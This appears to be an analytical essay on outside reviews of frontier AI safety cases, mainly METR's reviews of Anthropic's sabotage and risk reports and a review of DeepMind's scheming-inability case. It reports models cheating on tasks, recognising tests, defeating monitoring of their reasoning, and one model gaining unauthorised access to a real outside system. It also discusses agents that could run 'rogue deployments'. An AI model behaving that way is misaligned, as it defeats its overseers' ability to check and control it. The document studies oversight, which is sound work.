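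A case should also have an expiry date tied to something measurable. DeepMind had limited its case to "immediate successors" released within four months, which the reviewers considered too informal. They pointed out that developers are always trying to improve a model's planning and awareness of context, which make it more useful, so ordinary product work gradually weakens the argument. The review came out long after the four months had passed.

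Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, to offset the author's bias towards finding it safe. They should list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list, and ask early for anything missing. The team thought it could have quickly rejected the case on grounds it found at the start if it had been in closer contact with DeepMind.

It is unclear how much the elaborate method added. The team had already noted many of the later findings as doubts on first reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. The six had studied the method the week before, so they already had some training in it, and there was no comparison group of experts reading without it. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the team was not a neutral judge of its value. The two members who formally graded the evidence found the exercise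 valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

This was also one review of one case. The reviewers worked from the public paper, ran no tests, and did not have DeepMind's transcripts or logs, whereas METR saw non-public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. They could show that the conclusion did not follow from the published scores, but they could not check whether the scores were right.

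### What DeepMind changed

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised six days before the review's date, does not mention the reviewers, but it settles one of their questions. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, and the framework now defines it as release to Google employees.

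The revision also relies more on the argument from inability. Stealth and situational awareness now form a tracked capability level, a new category for risks of significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches this level gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk, but DeepMind requires a full safety case only at its higher, critical levels. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to do serious damage. The reviewers' doubts about whether the tests can show this now apply to a formal rule. DeepMind still cites the 2025 paper as a reference on safety cases.

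The reviewers had also noted on first reading, without developing the point, that the safety case covered whether a model *could* scheme but not whether it tended to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* addresses the second question. Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester was set up to provoke them. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5.

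DeepMind's reporting since then has been uneven. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains on machine learning research and misalignment for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving details, and judged the model too inconsistent to reach a threshold. In October 2026, it published a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He reported that the model recognised tests much more often than its predecessor, and that it could often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a motive to, though this somewhat reduced its performance on hard tasks. These findings would make it harder for DeepMind to apply its 2025 argument to that model.

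## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had far more material for reviewing Anthropic's arguments than DeepMind's six outside reviewers had for their review, including unpublished drafts, internal documents and answers from the staff who wrote them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit that built RE-Bench. It also estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

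Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's claims that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion every time, but it grew steadily more critical of how well Anthropic's evidence supported it.

| Review | Claim reviewed | What METR saw | Verdict on the evidence | Verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible risk that the models contribute to catastrophe through sabotage | Full text, an internal review, sample test data, a completed checklist, answers in writing and in calls, one structured interview | Mostly adequate, with three significant problems | Agrees |
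| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, for a newer model | Full text, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, METR's own tests | Several supporting claims weak | Agrees, partly because weeks of public use had been uneventful |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some internal monitoring results, METR's own tests | Inadequate | Agrees, because of evidence from outside the report |
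| October 2026, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 | The internal version of the report only | "Far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment | Agrees as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |

### The checklist and the interview

Anthropic wrote its first report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by hiding flaws in code, corrupting its successors' training data or deliberately doing poor safety research. The report described nine such pathways and made three general claims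 against all of them: Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR started its official review on 20 August 2025. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the unredacted draft, the planned redactions and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

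METR then wrote an assurance checklist, a list of the assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and why. It had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. It published the questions but could not publish the answers. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities Anthropic's danger thresholds are about;
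- the model did no unusually large amount of computation between one visible word and the next, where it might reason unseen;
- training had not penalised the model for writing out thoughts about scheming or deception;
- no version of the model had been caught underperforming on purpose;
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen.

An outside tester can't observe any of these things. If one of the assumptions is false, the test results can be misleading even though every score is correct. A developer can later excuse an omission from a system card by saying that nobody asked, but it can't excuse a false answer to a specific question that way. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

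To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's method was sound, but it had barely begun to use it, and one interview provides very little evidence. If one answer in ten is false, and any given employee has a 20% chance of knowing this and revealing it (both numbers are invented), a single clean interview lowers the chance that an answer is false from 10% to about 8%. Ten clean interviews with people who know different things would lower it to about 1%.

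METR's written follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and training pressure on that reasoning can make it less revealing, a concern that came up again with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It later discussed the matter publicly in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

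Anthropic discovered this error in its own answer because METR asked a specific enough question. No outside reader could have caught it.

### Separate marks for information, reasoning and agreement

METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims on adequacy of information, analytical rigour, and whether METR agreed with them. Adequacy of information concerned whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly or had left gaps it could easily have filled by sharing a little more. Analytical rigour concerned whether the reasoning supported the claim. For each of these two ratings, METR could mark a claim as sufficient, as having non-critical problems, or as having critical problems. Critical problems were severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion.

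METR found no critical problems, but it found non-critical ones with the information behind three claims and with the reasoning behind three. It agreed outright with 14 claims and "mostly" with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and that it lacked stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic argued that a model would have to plan carefully to conceal bad motives everywhere, and that Opus 4 couldn't plan that carefully without writing the plan down. METR answered that concealment might not require a plan, because a model could learn in training never to mention such goals, much as a person can avoid a subject out of habit. It might learn to recognise tests in the same way. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence.

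METR also raised smaller objections. Anthropic had counted Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex schemes, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. Anthropic had also cited exercises in which auditors found misbehaviour that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought this misbehaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that auditors were bound to find it, and that the exercises therefore gave little evidence about whether they would find subtler kinds.

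An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. Some of the published issues were new, so METR must have dropped more than eleven of the original ones. Anthropic had fixed some by rewriting its report and answered others in conversation or in writing. The count therefore fell partly because the report's public argument improved and partly because METR learned more. Readers of Anthropic's published report benefit only from the improved argument, and they can't tell how much it improved.

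METR also examined Anthropic's redactions in the public version and considered them small and reasonable. But it asked Anthropic to summarise one group of them, on how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from their predecessors, because its own agreement depended partly on that material. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of the alignment tests

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report that reached the same conclusion about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed again, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of 15 claims, compared with three of 16 the year before. METR rated the information sufficient wherever that rating applied. It had stopped asking Anthropic to explain its evidence more fully and now mostly argued that the evidence did not prove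 enough.

The two sets of ratings aren't quite comparable, because the 2025 figures describe Anthropic's report after two months of revision and the 2026 figures describe it as METR first received it. METR fixed this by publishing a second review, of Anthropic's revised text. The count fell from eight significant and 15 minor issues to six significant and nine minor, so the revised 2026 report still had twice as many significant issues as the revised 2025 one. METR told readers to prefer its review of the original. It also labelled the issues it had dropped or downgraded only because of private answers from Anthropic, so readers can see where the published argument is insufficient without them.

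METR marked as "uncertain" the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the assessment's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR and other outsiders had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating is minor compared with sabotage, but METR cited it because an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour might also miss serious misbehaviour.

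Here METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and also added its own results, which the Frontier Model Forum would class as a robustness assessment. Its other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, mainly a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted Anthropic to predict specific long tasks that the model would fail, so that outsiders could test the predictions.

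Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

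METR also noticed a change that anyone could have found by comparing the two public reports. The 2025 report listed the assumptions its conclusion depended on, including that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. The new report left out this assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it, because a Claude model working inside a less careful company would have more chances to do harm. Stein-Perlman had similarly noticed Anthropic's changed account of its laboratory benchmark.

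In its summary of the review, METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That support now looks a little weaker. In September, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. The model was taking part in a hacking test, and a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. This does not contradict METR, which was writing about public use. But Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August, and a lack of known incidents is strong evidence only if someone has searched for them thoroughly.

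### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the evidence

METR's May 2026 review is the clearest example in these cases of a reviewer agreeing with a developer without merely repeating its claim. METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating AI research because it could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. AI research is the field Anthropic knows best, and the company treated progress there as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low.

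Anthropic's automated tests of these abilities had mostly stopped being informative because the models did so well on them, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

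| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up | As Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

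METR had itself repeated the mistake two months earlier, in its March review. There it criticised Anthropic for making the survey sound more conclusive than it was, but wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It found the missing answer only after asking Anthropic for details of the follow-up. METR's tone was critical both times, so readers can't always tell from a reviewer's tone whether it has checked a claim or only repeated it.

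The missing answer changes the result by only one person in 16. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes more serious faults. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "under 50%". Sixteen people who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%, but only the second group's views would justify calling the risk very low. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so the follow-up could turn a yes into a no but never the reverse. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

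The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a more dangerous level on the company's scale, and it labelled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could answer accurately even with neutral wording, because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI affects their work.

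METR then questioned both inferences Anthropic drew from the survey. It thought AI research would probably be automated before research on weapons or hacking, but wanted Anthropic to explain why. It objected more strongly to the idea that danger begins only with full automation. METR argued that AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

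METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests showed that the model couldn't do the work, and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A reviewer who was just repeating Anthropic's claim would have no reason to find fault with the evidence for it. Because METR explained what its agreement depended on, readers can judge how much weight to give that agreement.

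METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 relied partly on months of public use, which a model kept off general sale doesn't have. METR explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview. For an unreleased model, an outsider would have METR-style tests, if Anthropic allowed them, and evidence like Anthropic's survey, which METR had just found inadequate. Even for Opus 4.6, the absence of public reports of automated AI research is the weaker half of METR's outside evidence, because an AI company would probably be the first to achieve it and might not announce it.

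METR again published two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In the second, it raised its mark for information to "sufficient" because Anthropic planned to describe the missing answer properly. It left the overall verdict unchanged, since a more accurate description would not make the survey itself any stronger.

Anthropic addressed the risks from automated R&D again in its August 2026 report. METR responded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November alongside its study of research speed inside the company. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

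### Low risk because of limited ability

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic made several arguments that support one another: that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any remaining misalignment. Among the limitations, it listed that models may recognise tests more often than it believed.

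In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

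Like DeepMind's argument from inability, this reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's other arguments were supposed to hold for stronger models, but METR found those arguments inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes the company's "low" rating weaker evidence that the risk is low.

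The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, METR had judged that redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, but by October the difference between the versions mattered. This is why access to non-public evidence is useful, though the public can't see the examples and has to trust METR's account of them.

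METR thus wrote its harshest review with some of its most limited access. One explanation is that the models had improved, so the same kind of evidence ruled out less than before, and Anthropic's own rating had moved in the same direction. Another is that METR had no long exchange of questions and answers this time. In the earlier reviews, private answers had led METR to drop or soften several objections, and a similar exchange might have removed some of the October criticisms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

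Even a short summary can report METR's two verdicts separately. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz headed his item on the review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". "Affirms" is a bit strong for a best guess, and the heading omits the reason for the guess, which is what matters for the next model. The heading is still a much better guide to the review than either half alone.

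### Answers METR could not check

An obvious objection to METR's reviews is that they depended on what Anthropic told it. When METR accepted that there had been no dramatic jump in ability, it relied on Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, which it could not directly verify. It received only summaries of the survey follow-up conversations, and it interviewed one employee about the checklist. Anthropic decided what access to grant, and critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

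METR was open about most of this. It stated which answers it could not verify and marked many of the places where confidential material had influenced it. In the two reviews of Opus 4.6, it also relied heavily on its own tests and the public record, neither of which Anthropic supplied. The objection is strongest for the October 2025 review, which relied less on METR's own measurements, and the October 2026 review, which used only Anthropic's report.

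When METR asked, Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure on the model's reasoning and disclosed the missing survey response. In July 2026, Anthropic announced three security incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set from tests with internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, the one from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR had advised the company ten months earlier to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents if it wanted to use their absence as evidence.

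Anthropic supplied the facts behind all three corrections, though each one embarrassed it. This suggests that outsiders can expose carelessness well by asking questions, and carelessness seems to be fairly common in these reports. Questions are much less useful against a company that intends to deceive, because it would give consistent false answers. METR would then have to find a contradiction in raw records or hear about it from an employee, and a single interview with someone who answered a company-wide call is poor protection. So the objection is right about deliberate deception but mostly wrong about honest error, and nothing METR has published shows which is the bigger danger.

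### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

METR's reviews led Anthropic to rewrite its arguments, but that does not necessarily make its models safer. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked across the industry for evidence that outside evaluations make models safer. The Harvard researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

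Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no qualifying public response, not the share of warnings that companies ignored. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the outside finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not having responded. The 25 findings with a qualifying response, 14% of the total, are therefore better read as a minimum for how often companies act. The figure measures much more directly how often outsiders can tell that a company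 acted on their work, and it is low. The Belfer Center concluded more narrowly that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify.

Most of METR's criticisms of Anthropic are about arguments rather than specific hazards, so they probably fall outside the 211. But later documents show some of what happened to the recommendations METR made in October 2025.

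| METR's advice in October 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic had suggested steps towards this for future models, but in April 2026 it disclosed the training error that had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring system |
| Find ways to put an upper limit on what models can do on tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours | In March 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's main evidence of such limits was a survey of 16 people |
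| Test whether the model can tell tests from real use | In March 2026, METR's main disagreement was still about models recognising tests |
| Check how well monitors catch known misbehaviour | In August 2026, Anthropic's report included evaluations of its automated monitoring, but METR thought the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested |

The table shows that METR raised some of the same problems a second time, when the models were stronger, and still agreed that the risk was low. It can't show how hard Anthropic tried. The training error was an accident, and nobody may yet be able to build tests that no model can recognise as tests. The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. METR's reviews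 end with recommendations, but Anthropic has no deadline for answering them.

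## METR's redacted report on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judged arguments that Anthropic had written. On 5 November 2026 it published its own argument, based on the company's internal records, about how much AI is speeding up AI research there. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. This matters because a developer whose models help build better models might reach dangerous abilities suddenly, with little time to prepare. Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

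### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly six person-months over the eleven weeks. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent four person-months and worked only from a public paper.

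METR received most of the data it asked for, though in a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the material, but Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, computing budgets, headcount, code output, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI agents had done by themselves. METR also held about 15 interviews, whose scope was fixed in advance and left out particularly sensitive topics.

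Two Anthropic researchers helped throughout. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of speed-up. They met often with METR's staff, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. An outsider could hardly have made sense of the records without such help, but it meant that employees of the company under review prepared some of the evidence.

### Where the factor of two comes from

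The main public measurement uses an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. It found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, so the company made as much progress in the following 12 months as it would have in nearly 23 months at the earlier rate.

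| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, the same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

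The choice of method matters because a ratio of 1.4 would mean about 17 months of progress in a year, while 1.1 would mean about 13, which is not a dramatic change. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading.

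Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR knew them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that hard to argue, but outsiders can't test them.

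METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and called this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

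Anthropic's employees reported much bigger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

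METR also listed reasons why its conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on vaguer work, so METR limited its claim to "well-specified tasks". Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make growth in any later period look faster by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates still seemed to be rising when METR finished.

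Only "most" of the METR staff on the project accepted the doubling. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since research usually gets harder as it advances and Anthropic depends on ever more computing power. That earlier doubt counts somewhat in the finding's favour, because a team that expects a speed-up may find one in ambiguous data. But readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

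### The terms, and what Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and published a version with much of the evidence removed. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, though METR warned that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

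METR wrote that its report does not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to have weighed conflicting evidence sensibly, which requires much more trust than relying on it to report a figure accurately.

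Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still weighing it, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

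The safety reason for redaction is serious, because describing a training method that doubled the pace at one company could double it at five. But the commercial reason supports the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which of the two decided a given cut. The safety reason is also weaker for some kinds of evidence, since a competitor learns much less about how to go faster from a percentage gain in efficiency than from a description of a method. METR's table may help readers guess which kind of evidence was redacted, but any dispute over a single passage has to stay between METR and Anthropic.

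*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that METR read, which gives some idea of what a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

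Anthropic's public sentence was compatible with its best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But readers would have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold, when its staff thought they might already have crossed it. METR could point this out because it had seen both texts, and because the redaction terms left it room to embarrass the company on a specific point.

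### What commentators did with the conclusion

Most news outlets repeated METR's figures with attribution. The Indian Express listed them as key takeaways. Infobae reported the doubling along with the range from 1.3 to 3, mentioned METR's low opinion of the Slack polls, and covered the redactions under a separate heading. Infobae was also restating the report, but its readers learned how uncertain METR was and why they could not check the figures.

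Patrick Wood drew a stronger conclusion from less evidence. In an introduction to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of the report, Wood shortened a personal estimate of the doubling time for AI's abilities from 3.1 months to 3.0. Wood's reasons were that METR used the word "acceleration" 153 times and that its reasoning was sound. A word count can't show whether anything has accelerated, and Wood had to judge the reasoning without the evidence METR relied on most.

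Mowshowitz read the report closely and adopted its conclusion. He quoted METR's caveats at length and regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. But his summary is stronger than METR's. He called the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, whereas METR had said that values in that range would not surprise it. He also wrote that there were no clear bottlenecks. METR had written that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but that it was not confident in this assessment and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

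He then offered what he called a naive extrapolation, in which full recursive self-improvement, with AI systems developing their own successors, may be less than a year away. METR did not make that forecast. Mowshowitz said the report had changed his mind only slightly because he already believed progress was accelerating, and that he was surprised METR had not believed this too.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's official verdict, in its companion review, was more cautious and covered only the models Anthropic had in mid-July, so quoting Cotra's view as METR's finding would overstate what METR concluded.

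Sceptics, like believers, relied on METR. Those who think the real figure is nearer 1.4 took that number from METR's report, and the best arguments against the index also come from the report's list of limitations. Nobody outside could rerun the calculation with the unreleased models or look for a bottleneck that METR had missed. Readers of a system card depend on the developer's account of its own tests, whereas readers of this report depended mainly on METR and, to some extent, on Anthropic, which had supplied METR's data.

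That is an improvement, because METR has less reason than Anthropic to bias the answer. But it places a lot of trust in one small team. If METR misread the hidden evidence, every commentator who adopted its figure is wrong in the same way, so their agreement adds no evidence that the figure is right. Several critics of Mythos Preview had the same problem, because they all relied on one company's experiment.

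Even without new data, a second qualified reader of the full 100 pages would help, because they might interpret the ambiguous parts differently. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly so that lawmakers could see the full report. Giving a few other evaluators the same confidential access would serve much the same purpose without a legal fight.

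### Four companies and fewer redactions

METR had published a broader assessment in May with far less redacted. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. According to its redaction statement, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

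METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes deep access. METR tested the most capable internal models at all four companies, could read the models' written reasoning, and received non-public information, such as how the companies used the models. It organised its findings around means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

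METR did not need the companies' approval for its conclusions, but the companies had some control over the evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each could then approve which non-public evidence was shared beyond that report, according to a METR post quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR probably had to leave out so much more in November mainly because of the subject. METR can use its own tasks to test whether an agent can evade monitoring, and the results belong to METR. It can learn how fast a company's research is moving only from the company's records of its training methods and efficiency, which competitors would want to see. If that is right, redactions will be heaviest wherever the question is about a developer's progress, and an outside evaluator can't avoid this by being better at testing. McCandlish's reply is consistent with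 this explanation, though it doesn't rule out that Anthropic was simply more cautious as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

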